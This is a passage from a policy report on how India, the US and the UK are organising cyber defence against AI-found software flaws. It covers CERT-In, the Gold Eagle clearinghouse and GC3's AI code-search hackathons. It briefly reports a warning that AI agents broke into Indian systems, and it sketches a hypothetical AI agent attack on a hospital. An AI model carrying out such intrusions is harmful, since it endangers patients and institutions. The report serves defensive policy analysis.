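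The paper did not appear that month. In early December an official said it was nearly ready but that new developments kept making the text out of date, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*. The latest were advances in AI models and concerns about encryption, on which American agencies had just issued their warning. Neither of the two officials who spoke to the newspaper would give a release date. One suggested that the AI rules could follow the example of cyber defence, where individual sectors have their own response teams alongside CERT-In.

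None of these accounts mentions a command centre. The draft law may still include one, since a single body could run the response to a crisis even if sector regulators write the detailed rules. But the government must first publish the paper, consult on it, write a bill and get it through Parliament. If the centre depends on that law, it is unlikely to start work until well into 2027.

### Who does what now

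Four bodies do most of the work that the centre would coordinate. Bharadwaj describes their duties as the government revised them in 2024.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | IT ministry | Receives incident reports, issues warnings and directions, approves security auditors | Leaves criminal investigation to others |
| National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) | National Technical Research Organisation, an intelligence agency | Warns and guides the operators of critical systems | Covers only systems whose loss would seriously harm the country |
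| Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) | Home Ministry | Gathers evidence, links police forces with banks and telecoms companies, blocks SIM cards and websites used for fraud | Policing belongs to the states |
| National Security Council Secretariat | Prime Minister's Office | Gives overall coordination and strategic direction, runs national exercises | Coordinates the others but does not command them |

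The secretariat's National Cyber Security Coordinator liaises between agencies but has no executive authority over them. *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a policy brief from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, calls this a crucial limitation.

Sources disagree about CERT-In's powers. Bharadwaj thinks it cannot investigate or enforce, but its director general, Sanjay Bahl, says in Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate* that its 2022 rules give it "enough teeth". He says it often penalises companies that ignore its notices, though he gave no figures. They could both be right if CERT-In punishes companies that fail to report incidents or answer its notices, but leaves the crimes themselves to the police.

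The four bodies answer to three different parts of government and have disputed their duties in the past. The Home Ministry once tried to claim CERT-In, according to reports that Bharadwaj cites. The secretariat is also responsible for national strategy, on which it has moved slowly. A task force drawn from 14 agencies and ministries began updating the 2013 cybersecurity policy in 2019, but the government had still not released the draft by September 2025. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said officials were discussing how to update the policy and had not settled the details.

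### A hospital, then a bank

In 2022 a cyber attack hit five servers at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), India's leading public hospital. All five hosted parts of e-Hospital, an NIC application that handles registration, appointments and admissions. Bhattacharjee recounts that the hospital had to go back overnight to printed cards it had given up years before.

In a hypothetical attack in 2026, a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a state-run hospital with similar software. The agent gets in at 1 a.m. through a flaw in the registration system. It copies patients' phone numbers and finds the accounts office's password for its bank's payment service. By 3 a.m. it is sending money out of the hospital's account and messaging patients in the bank's name. The hospital notices the attack at 7 a.m., and the bank notices at 9 a.m.

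The hospital must report to CERT-In by 1 p.m. If the NIC hosts the software, the NIC's own response team is also involved. NCIIPC counts health and banking among the critical sectors, so it may be involved with both the hospital and the bank, but a modest state hospital might not meet its definition of a critical system. The state police open a case, and I4C can help them with evidence and tracing the stolen money. The bank must report to CERT-In by 3 p.m. and separately to the RBI. Once the main duties of the 2023 data protection law take effect, the hospital and the bank may both have to report the loss of personal data too. Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that such duties now fall due at about the same time, while most companies' plans leave legal work to a later phase.

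Much of the overlap is an annoyance, because the hospital's few engineers would spend the morning answering similar questions from several offices when they should be restoring the registration system. The duplication has some value, since CERT-In receives both reports and is well placed to see that the two incidents are one attack. Under the six-hour rule, though, CERT-In might not have both reports until twelve hours after the agent got into the payment service.

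No single body has clear authority over the whole response. Somebody has to decide whether to cut the hospital off from the payment service, which would stop the theft but also stop the hospital paying its suppliers. Somebody also has to tell every other hospital with the same software to take it offline, perhaps before a patch exists. The RBI can instruct the bank and the state government can instruct the hospital, but neither can instruct both. The police want the servers left untouched as evidence, while the doctors want them wiped and working again. The National Cyber Security Coordinator can bring all these people together but cannot overrule them. CERT-In comes closest to having the necessary authority, because it can issue directions to many kinds of organisation, but it would be asking a hospital to turn away patients on its instructions.

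### One command, or the chain that exists

Policy Circle's *AI command centre can plug cyber governance gaps* makes the fullest case for the centre, based on speed and jurisdiction. In its main example, an attacker uses AI to find flaws in a state power grid's systems, spreads false stories about the blackout, attacks payment systems in the region and impersonates officials. Each part falls to a different agency, and the attack continues while the agencies agree on who leads.

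Policy Circle proposes a centre that would run exercises, test risky models and, above all, set the rules for a crisis in advance: who alerts whom, which agency leads when power and payments fail together, what private firms must share, and when the government may restrict a model. The centre would not approve AI products, and banking, health and energy would keep their own regulators. Policy Circle thinks ministries could agree on all this before any AI law exists, but it expects the centre to fail if the IT ministry, the Home Ministry, the regulators and the states compete over it.

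In July, Bahl told Mint that there was "no confusion" in the structure, with the secretariat at the top and CERT-In below it as the main body for reporting and investigation in every sector. He said there was no gap in coordination because the RBI and SEBI report to CERT-In. Bahl runs CERT-In, the agency with the most to lose from a rival, although it might well have formed the core of the new centre. His argument is also about the flow of information. In the hospital case, the reports would all arrive where he says they would, but people who do not work for him would then have to act on them, and that would be the difficulty.

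Krishnan agreed that the structure was clear, but said that sharing information effectively was vital and that the ministry was working to "bridge the gaps". He is the senior official in the ministry that was supposed to house the new centre, and he spoke less than three weeks after the report. Either the plan had made little progress or he did not want to discuss it.

In its May brief, published before the plan became public, the Takshashila Institution proposed something smaller. A task force in the National Cyber Security Coordinator's office would track models with offensive abilities, study how attackers might use them, and write response plans for operators of critical infrastructure. Researchers and companies would supply the AI expertise that the government lacks. The task force would only make recommendations, which would keep it small and avoid creating another permanent body. The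 brief also proposed that NCIIPC monitor critical systems continuously, using live network data, and rely less on periodic audits.

The choice between the two designs depends on whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of authority does more harm. Takshashila's task force would help with knowledge, and it could have started in May without a new law. It would not decide whether to disconnect the hospital, because it would send its recommendations to the same coordinator whose lack of executive power the brief criticises. A command centre could make that decision, but Parliament would first have to pass a law giving it the power. Most of what Policy Circle wants could come sooner through a written agreement among the existing bodies on who leads in each kind of crisis. Deadlines for the states would still need a firmer legal basis.

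### Warnings and deadlines

Government agencies continued to act while the plan was stalled. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called in the banks to discuss Mythos and told the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint mechanism to respond to such threats. On 26 April CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory on frontier AI. It told organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours and to assume that attackers could exploit any newly disclosed flaw within hours, according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Indian Firms And Individuals Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). It advised small businesses to take cheaper measures, such as requiring more than a password to log in. CERT-In also warned of failures that spread from one connected system to another, as in the hospital case, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude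 Mythos concerns*.

A month later the agency replaced the single 24-hour target with a graded one. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), a 38-page document dated 25 May, suggests these limits:

| Type of flaw | Suggested time limit |
|---|---|
| Already in use by attackers, on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
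| Critical and exposed to the outside | 1 day |
| Already in use by attackers, on internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |
| No patch available | Isolate the system, restrict access or switch off the feature until there is one |

The blueprint also has a 60-day timetable. Organisations should list their critical systems and fix the worst flaws in the first week, strengthen monitoring and rehearse a ransomware attack by day 30, and stage simulated attacks on themselves by day 60.

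The shortest patching limit is 12 hours, compared with CISA's three days, but CERT-In calls its limits "indicative". The blueprint restates the existing reporting duty but creates no new legal obligations, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In's new AI cybersecurity guidelines call for 12-hour patch windows*. Khaitan & Co think that such documents carry more weight than their wording implies. In past enforcement matters, CERT-In has asked organisations to show that they followed its advisories, so a company that ignored the April advisory could have to justify that decision after a breach.

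CERT-In's twelve-hour target is too short for a hospital to patch its X-ray machines if it must test each update on them first. The hospital can still meet the target by taking a machine off the network, which protects the data but is somewhat worse for patients.

Mint cites a study by the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, and the consultancy BCG, which found that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 745 days in the 2022 financial year to 44 days in 2026. The fall is a stronger case for firm patching deadlines than for a crisis command, because a department can fix a flaw in 44 days without help from a control room.

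The blueprint's last page gives contact details for a "CERT-In AI Cyber Defence Center", so CERT-In seems to have set up some kind of AI desk a month before anyone reported a plan for a national centre.

On 30 July, Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told Parliament that CERT-In had held ten exercises on frontier AI threats in June and July, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations in sectors including power, banking, telecoms and health (ANI, *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada*, 2026). CERT-In also issued guidelines in June telling equipment makers and technology suppliers to use AI to test the security of their products. On average, about four people from each organisation attended the exercises, which is enough to introduce a security team to the problem. Prasada's figures cover only attendance, so they don't show whether anyone responded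 faster afterwards.

### Testing with weaker models

CERT-In also looks for software flaws itself, on a closed test platform that officials call a sandbox or "war room". It runs open-source and other available AI models on software that Indian organisations use and alerts the owners to any flaws. Much of the work has been with public-sector financial companies. Goswami (2026) writes in *Building India's Cyber Shield* that the tests have extended to government login systems and to Aadhaar, the national identity system. According to Mint, CERT-In had been building the platform for six months by July, so the work began before Anthropic announced Mythos.

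Krishnan estimated that the models in the sandbox had about 60 percent of Mythos's overall performance. IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a news agency report, gives a range of 60 to 70 percent. Neither report identifies the test behind these figures. If the gap lies mostly in exploiting flaws, where Epoch AI found Mythos's lead clearest, the sandbox would be fairly good at finding weak points but poor at showing which ones an attacker could use. Overworked engineers need this information before they choose what to fix.

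By November CERT-In also had access to Mythos. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports that the agency was running only small, controlled experiments, because the model runs on outside servers and it did not want to expose sensitive government data. According to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), the tests are likely to widen gradually if the early ones prove useful. For now, then, the strongest model is used only on the least sensitive material, while weaker models help protect the most important systems. The caution is understandable, since Mint's *India issues first ever AI agent cyber-attack warning* reports that in October CERT-In had warned that AI agents, many of them in developers' own trials, had broken into Indian systems.

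A strong model on Indian computers would remove the conflict. The government has reportedly asked Sarvam AI, a start-up, and BharatGen, a government-funded research project, to build one for cyber defence. Goswami writes that the models would run on isolated government machines and eventually help to protect critical infrastructure, and that officials have given no public timetable. By early December, there were no public reports of a finished model. India's national AI programme, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, had not produced a model comparable to Mythos by July.

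## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws

Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced on 14 July, is a US clearinghouse for software flaws, especially the many that AI models now find. Its job is narrower than that of the command centre Indian officials were still discussing at the time. Companies, researchers and agencies send in reports. Gold Eagle's staff and software remove duplicates, check which flaws are real, rank them, and help software makers and users fix them. Trump's June order on frontier AI gave the Treasury 30 days to form such a body, and it launched six weeks after the order.

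Nobody has to report anything to Gold Eagle or act on what it sends out. Security experts mostly agree that somebody should do this sorting, but disagree about whether it should be the government and whether the government put the right people in charge.

### The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). The order directed it to consult the national cyber director, CISA, and the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports. CISA sponsors the platform for reporting flaws. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, has the vaguest role. At the launch, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of a "wartime footing", but the White House did not say what his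 staff would do.

The White House also left open which agency would run daily operations and how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). CISA has since settled much of this. In August it announced that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. By September it had a contact address for industry partners who wanted to take part, which APTA passed on to public transport agencies in *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026).

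Security professionals criticised the choice of the Treasury. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's paper on Fable 5 and runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinating flaws depends on trust. Researchers and software makers have built that trust over decades with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a unit of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and have working relationships with CISA. The Treasury, she said, "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships." Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about flaws. He wants the government to rehire the staff CISA has lost and rebuild its partnerships.

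The Treasury has some claim to the job. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so many early reports were likely to come from firms already in contact with the Treasury. It is also one of seven federal bodies that share information about threats under a 2015 law. Treasury OIG (2026) is the fifth of its inspector general's two-yearly reports on that work. But sharing signs of attack with banks gives the Treasury no standing with volunteers who maintain free software. CISA's growing part in Gold Eagle answers this objection better than anything the Treasury has done.

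### What it means to deconflict a scan

The order requires the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, a military term for keeping friendly forces out of one another's way. Suppose ten teams each have the computing power to scan 20 programs. Without coordination, they may all pick the same 20 famous ones. If Gold Eagle divides up the list, they can scan 200. A senior official told The Record that the aim was to stop people wasting resources on scanning for, or fixing, the same flaws (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

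Moussouris replies that this works only for "the people inside the tent," and that researchers everywhere else will scan what they like and write to the maintainers directly. She thinks the government could realistically hope to coordinate its own agencies' scans.

Restricted access to the strongest models helps the administration. In June only about 200 organisations had Mythos, few enough for a government to talk to. This advantage shrinks as comparable models spread. Anthropic has said it will take part in Gold Eagle, but the administration has not named the other participants.

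Some repeat scanning is also useful. Mozilla found far more flaws in Firefox when it searched again with a stronger model. Gold Eagle would therefore need to record which model scanned each program and when.

### One flaw on its way through

In a hypothetical case, a bank's security team uses an AI model to check an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that a malformed file can make the library run an attacker's commands, and it writes a working exploit. The bank uses the library in its document system and does not know that the makers of a control panel for water pumps also use it.

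The team could write directly to the library's maintainer. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people who find flaws to keep doing this. He describes Gold Eagle as "a place you go when you know something needs national coordination." This flaw needs it because nobody has a list of the products that contain the library. CISA and industry spent months responding to a 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and much of that work was finding out which software contained the tool.

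The report goes through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which has been the usual channel to CISA since 2020 and is open to anyone. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description with proof if possible, what an attacker needs beforehand and would gain, and which tools the finder used. Finders can give a pseudonym. Officials have described the link between VINCE and Gold Eagle in two ways. At the launch they called VINCE the intake for Gold Eagle. In August CISA described Gold Eagle as separate software that takes in reports of AI-found flaws in bulk and opens a VINCE case for each one that qualifies, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). People with ordinary reports should keep using VINCE directly.

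The next step is to check for duplicates. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory do this for CISA. They search existing CVE records, old cases and past publications, and open a case if the flaw is new. Gold Eagle has to do the same at far greater volume. Duplicates can be hard to recognise because one finder may describe the line of code that fails and another the file that makes it fail.

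In this case a student reported the same flaw two days earlier, so the analyst merges the two reports. The duplicate is still somewhat useful because it suggests that a criminal may soon find the flaw too. If Gold Eagle counts duplicates before discarding them, it can gauge a flaw's urgency with little extra work.

Somebody then checks the flaw by running the exploit against a clean copy of the library. Lorenc thinks worry about this step is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations that use Mythos and similar models have learned to separate real flaws from nonsense. Joshua Copeland, a security director quoted in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, still wants minimum standards of evidence and independent technical checks. Both positions make sense, because VINCE accepts reports from banks with Mythos as well as from strangers with weak models,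 and the banks will send better ones.

When flaws are ranked, the government can add information the bank lacks, such as which industries foreign hackers are preparing to attack. CISA and its partners warned this summer that attackers were using scripts written with AI to probe industrial controllers made by Siemens. A flaw that gives attackers access to water pumps would therefore rank near the top.

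The analyst now puts the bank and the student in touch with the library's maintainer and alerts the panel's makers. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the goal is for CISA, the makers and the finder to publish at the same time, so that users learn about the flaw and the remedy together.

Gold Eagle cannot make the maintainer write a patch or make the panel's makers adopt one. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that federal law lets the agency receive reports about flaws that affect critical infrastructure. The law does not let CISA order a private company to fix them. The administration says it offers practical help instead, with engineers from government and industry working together on triage and fixes.

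This is the better remedy for volunteer maintainers, because an order would not give them more time to fix flaws. For a commercial vendor that would rather ignore a flaw, the pressure to fix it comes mostly from the date on which the finder will publish it. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris calls voluntary investment insufficient. She suggests laws that make commercial vendors liable for flaws in their software, and public money for the people who maintain the free code those vendors use.

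Even if the patch is ready in three weeks, a small water utility might be unable to install it until it next shuts down its pumps. Until then, it needs to be told to take the panel off the internet. Lorenc considers such advice an important role for government. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that small operators and local governments stand to gain most, because they may lack the resources to find such problems themselves. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaking them.

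### When the queue grows

Each of these cases takes an analyst's time. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before analysts saw them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that could help. Suppose that 200 reports arrive each day. Forty percent repeat a flaw already on file, and a quarter of both the duplicates and the rest are false. Twenty analysts each clear five reports a day, or 100 in total. An unrecognised duplicate takes as long as a new report because the analyst checks the same flaw again.

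daily change in backlog = reports × (1 − duplicates removed) × (1 − false reports removed) − analysts × reports each clears

| What software removes before an analyst looks | Reports left for analysts each day | Change in backlog each day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | +100 |
| False reports only | 150 | +50 |
| Duplicates only | 120 | +20 |
| Both | 90 | −10 |

Without automation, 3,000 reports are waiting after 30 days, and a new report waits another 30 days. On these numbers it makes sense to automate the removal of duplicates first, because there are more of them than false reports and mistakes do less harm. If software wrongly files a report of a new flaw as a duplicate, the report stays attached to a case that a person will open, but a real flaw that software marks as false may never be seen again.

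The choice would change if false reports outnumbered duplicates. Few of Mythos Preview's reports were false alarms in Anthropic's own scan, but most were on curl. A service open to everyone will probably receive a higher share of false reports than Anthropic did.

If reports double to 400 a day, the backlog grows by 80 a day even with both filters working. The 20 analysts could keep up only if more than two thirds of the reports were duplicates. That may well happen, since people running similar models on the same popular programs will often find the same flaws.

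Faster sorting also sends more work to software makers. In the best case in the table, they learn about flaws sooner but still have 90 real ones a day to fix. Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by November, which supports Moussouris's argument that finding flaws was never the bottleneck.

### A store of unpatched flaws

Gold Eagle keeps a record of each flaw while the software's maker works on it. The number of open flaws on file is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each takes to fix. For example, if 90 real flaws arrived each day (an invented figure) and each took 90 days to fix, the records would hold details of 8,100 open flaws.

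Hackers would very much like to read them. Moussouris asks why anyone would attack more than a thousand separate projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf described the same danger to TechTarget.

CISA's own recent record on handling security reports is poor. In May 2026 a reporter told the agency that keys to some of its cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the researcher who found them had sent nine emails without an answer. Luta Security says the keys had been public for six months. CISA then had to write a plan for this kind of leak while responding to one. To its credit, it published an account of what went wrong, and six days later it and allied agencies published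 a guide on how to receive such reports.

The Treasury says intruders got into some systems of its financial crime bureau, FinCEN (Cybernews, *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*). Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that banking regulators had to reassure a House committee on 1 December after the breach of a Treasury system. There is no public sign that the leaked keys or the FinCEN intrusion exposed Gold Eagle's records.

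The administration can fairly reply that this risk existed before Gold Eagle. VINCE has held details of unpatched flaws since 2020, and every large software company has its own list. Gold Eagle makes one such list longer and better known. Moussouris recommends ordinary defences, such as strict access controls and a plan for responding to a breach. Fixing flaws faster also reduces the risk, because fewer unpatched flaws remain on the list.

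### CISA takes the platform in-house

On 17 September CISA replaced VINCE, which CERT/CC had hosted under CISA's sponsorship, with VINCE-NT. CISA pays for, hosts and runs the new system itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to submit it through VINCE-NT. People can still contact CERT/CC, but it no longer handles CISA's cases.

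Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) reports that people reporting flaws get a simpler form, analysts get better tools for identifying the worst flaws, and software does more of the work of publishing advisories. Everyone in a case can exchange messages and files inside the system. CISA now calls a vendor or maintainer a "supplier" and a researcher a "reporter". More usefully, advisories will describe affected products in a format closer to that of CVE records, which should make them easier for a hospital's scanning software to read.

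Active cases were to move to the new system within weeks, while old ones would stay in the original. SC Media asked CISA for details of the security improvements and the use of automation, but had received no reply when it published.

The transfer puts the reports, the analysts and the power to order federal agencies to patch in one agency. CISA also inherits CERT/CC's shortage of analysts, unless it has hired more people or its software is very good. The transfer also loses some of the trust that Moussouris described, because a researcher, particularly one outside the United States, may be less willing to report an unpatched flaw to a government agency than to a university centre that has handled such reports for decades.

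### Industry's own hubs

Companies had begun to build clearinghouses before the government opened its own.

| Hub | Who runs it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Coordinates the disclosure of flaws in open-source software |
| Athena | Chainguard, with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Organises findings about open-source software |
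| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes |

Stamos sees "no need for the government to step in here" because he thinks the private sector is doing the job well. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was unclear why the government needed a new clearinghouse when it could have given more resources to the existing ones. Moussouris found that Gold Eagle partly overlaps with all three industry projects, although preventing overlap is part of its purpose.

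Lorenc is more relaxed, although his firm runs Athena. He hopes the hubs will work together, and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order." CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them.

The hubs have closer ties to the people who write the code, and several have members with access to the strongest models. The government knows more about who is planning attacks, and can warn a rural water company that belongs to no industry group. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it needs the flowchart. If one finder reports the library flaw to Akrites and another reports it to Gold Eagle, there are two open cases for one bug, perhaps with different publication dates, and whichever hub publishes first would expose the other's users.

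Outside this group, California announced its own AI cyber defence programme for state systems and critical infrastructure in August. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, predicts that such programmes will help people find more flaws and find them faster.

### Three days for federal agencies

CISA's Directive 26-04 gives federal agencies three days to fix the worst flaws. Under the earlier rules they typically had two to three weeks to deal with a flaw that attackers were already using, according to SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA’s KEV with this form* (2026).

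Three days is very fast by the standards of most organisations. The same article cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which looked at flaws on CISA's list of those known to be under attack. In 2025, 69 percent of the recorded instances of these flaws were still unpatched after a week, and 35 percent after four weeks. The median organisation needed 43 days to finish patching. The percentages had barely changed since 2023, but the number of instances had more than quadrupled, to 527 million, so organisations were patching far more at about the same speed. The figures cover more than federal agencies and predate the directive.

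Moussouris objects to the directive's method. She thinks two, and possibly three, of its four tests are specific to each organisation, so no central body can set one patching order that always suits hospitals, banks and government departments.

That limits what Gold Eagle can do, but it could still establish whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can automate the attack. The answers are much the same for everybody, so it would only need to do this once. Only the water utility knows whether its panel faces the internet. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a conference in August, and CISA has recommended that organisations automate the ranking wherever they can. Organisations will have to combine a national feed of facts about flaws with their own list of machines, which many small operators do not keep.

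The CVE catalogue is also incomplete. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in August that CISA had acknowledged this in a directive and had told agencies to fix flaws missing from the catalogue. Gold Eagle could become one of the places where agencies learn about those flaws.

### The law that protects sharing

A bank that reports a flaw to the government and to rival banks risks customer lawsuits over the flaw, regulatory inquiries, and antitrust objections to working with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this legal risk. The act is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

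The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of attack or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, and when they monitor their own networks. It also exempts this cooperation from antitrust law. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), another note from Wiley Rein, explains that the Act keeps commercial information confidential once the government has it, preserves attorney-client privilege, and overrides conflicting state law.

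Congress wrote the Act to last ten years. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. On 3 February Trump signed a renewal, backdated to the first expiry, that ran to 30 September. A stopgap spending law then extended the Act to 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal, because he wants the law to address his concerns about free speech.

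Industry groups want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House has put that extension into its annual defence bill. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, the day Gold Eagle launched. The chamber was still at an impasse in November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). In early December the Act was still in force but due to expire within days.

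A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. A lapse would at least make company lawyers cautious, though Wiley Rein suggests that contracts with participants could provide some of the protection the Act gives. Congress backdated the renewal to cover the earlier gap, but a company deciding on 12 December whether to report a flaw could not rely on Congress doing so again.

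Renewing the Act might not be enough to make companies share. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that report flaws, and that companies may be most reluctant to report a flaw that has no fix yet. He cited the attack on the software company SolarWinds as a lesson in what companies risk when deciding whether and when to disclose. Participation in the government's automated sharing scheme also fell steeply while the Act was in force.

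### No published results

By early December neither the Treasury nor CISA had published any results from Gold Eagle, including how many reports it had received, how many were duplicates or false, how many led to a patch, or how long the patches took. The White House's launch statement said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no number. Anthropic's dashboard, despite its faults, does give outsiders figures.

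Moussouris had asked at the start for a baseline covering how many flaws get fixed, how long the fixes take and how often the same bugs return. Without one, she warned, "nobody will ever know if this helped." CISA could still make a partial comparison, using the time from report to patch before and after July, since the old VINCE system keeps its closed cases from 2020 onwards and VINCE-NT gives better statistics on new ones. It would have to compare similar kinds of flaw, because the number of reports rose steeply over the same months and the mix of affected software has probably changed.

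## The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre and Cyber Shield

In June 2026, a month before Gold Eagle opened, the British government published results from searching its own code with AI models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which ran the search, has a narrower role than Gold Eagle because it deals only with public-sector systems. The government also has a larger plan called Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that would find weaknesses and defend against attacks across government and critical infrastructure. GC3's trials give some idea of how much of that plan is feasible.

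### Coordination without command

GC3 is a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government set it up under its 2022 security strategy so that departments would respond together to attacks and newly found flaws, according to the UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan*. It covers the whole public sector. A researcher who finds a flaw in a government website and cannot reach the owner can report it to GC3, which will try to contact them, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Service*.

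DSIT no longer exists. *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that it merged with the business department. By the autumn, the culture and digital department, DCMS, was the NCSC's partner on Cyber Shield and was answering questions about the AI trials.

GC3 describes its role as coordination. Government organisations must follow a common Cyber Standard (cited in the UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy*), but in the AI trials each department decided what to fix first. CISA, by contrast, can give American federal agencies three days to fix a vulnerability. Britain may come to rely even less on orders, as *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Whitehall is moving away from mandatory controls after an audit exposed failures of the 2022 strategy.

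AISI measures what models can do in artificial tests, while GC3 tries them on real systems, where a high test score may not lead to any repairs. AISI's specialists helped with GC3's trials. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that the institute ran itself to see whether models could find unsafe settings in its research platform.

### A month of hackathons

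The trials were weekly in-person hackathons in which teams used frontier models to search government code. Nine organisations took part over a month. The main account is *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a paper by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) published on GOV.UK on 12 June. GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools.

One team ran each code repository through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A person then checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with the false alarms.

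Another team ran ordinary scanning tools and had a model follow up on the results. The model read the code, combined separate weaknesses into possible attack routes, and judged which findings were viable. A third organisation, which had already audited hundreds of its services, turned the lessons into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude so that every repository got the same checks.

The teams made 407 findings. Some were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had covered with other protections, and others were new. Departments fixed all the critical findings, and GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models' tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

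That price leaves out the time of the staff who attended every week, which was the scarcer resource. GC3 warns that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and that a badly planned search leaves already stretched security teams to do the checking. It does not say how many findings were false alarms, or whether people had checked the 407 before it counted them.

GC3 describes a critical flaw in a GitHub repository that supported an important digital service. An automated process ran whenever somebody commented on a proposed change, and it copied text from the comment into a step that executed it. GitHub normally restricts what a stranger's proposal can trigger, but the restriction did not apply here because the trigger was the comment. A stranger could therefore have run a command on GitHub's machine by writing it in a comment, and perhaps stolen the keys that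 the process used. With those keys, the stranger might have been able to approve changes to the service's code.

This flaw is hard to spot because it comes from how several steps fit together. GC3 says the models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

### What had to be in place first

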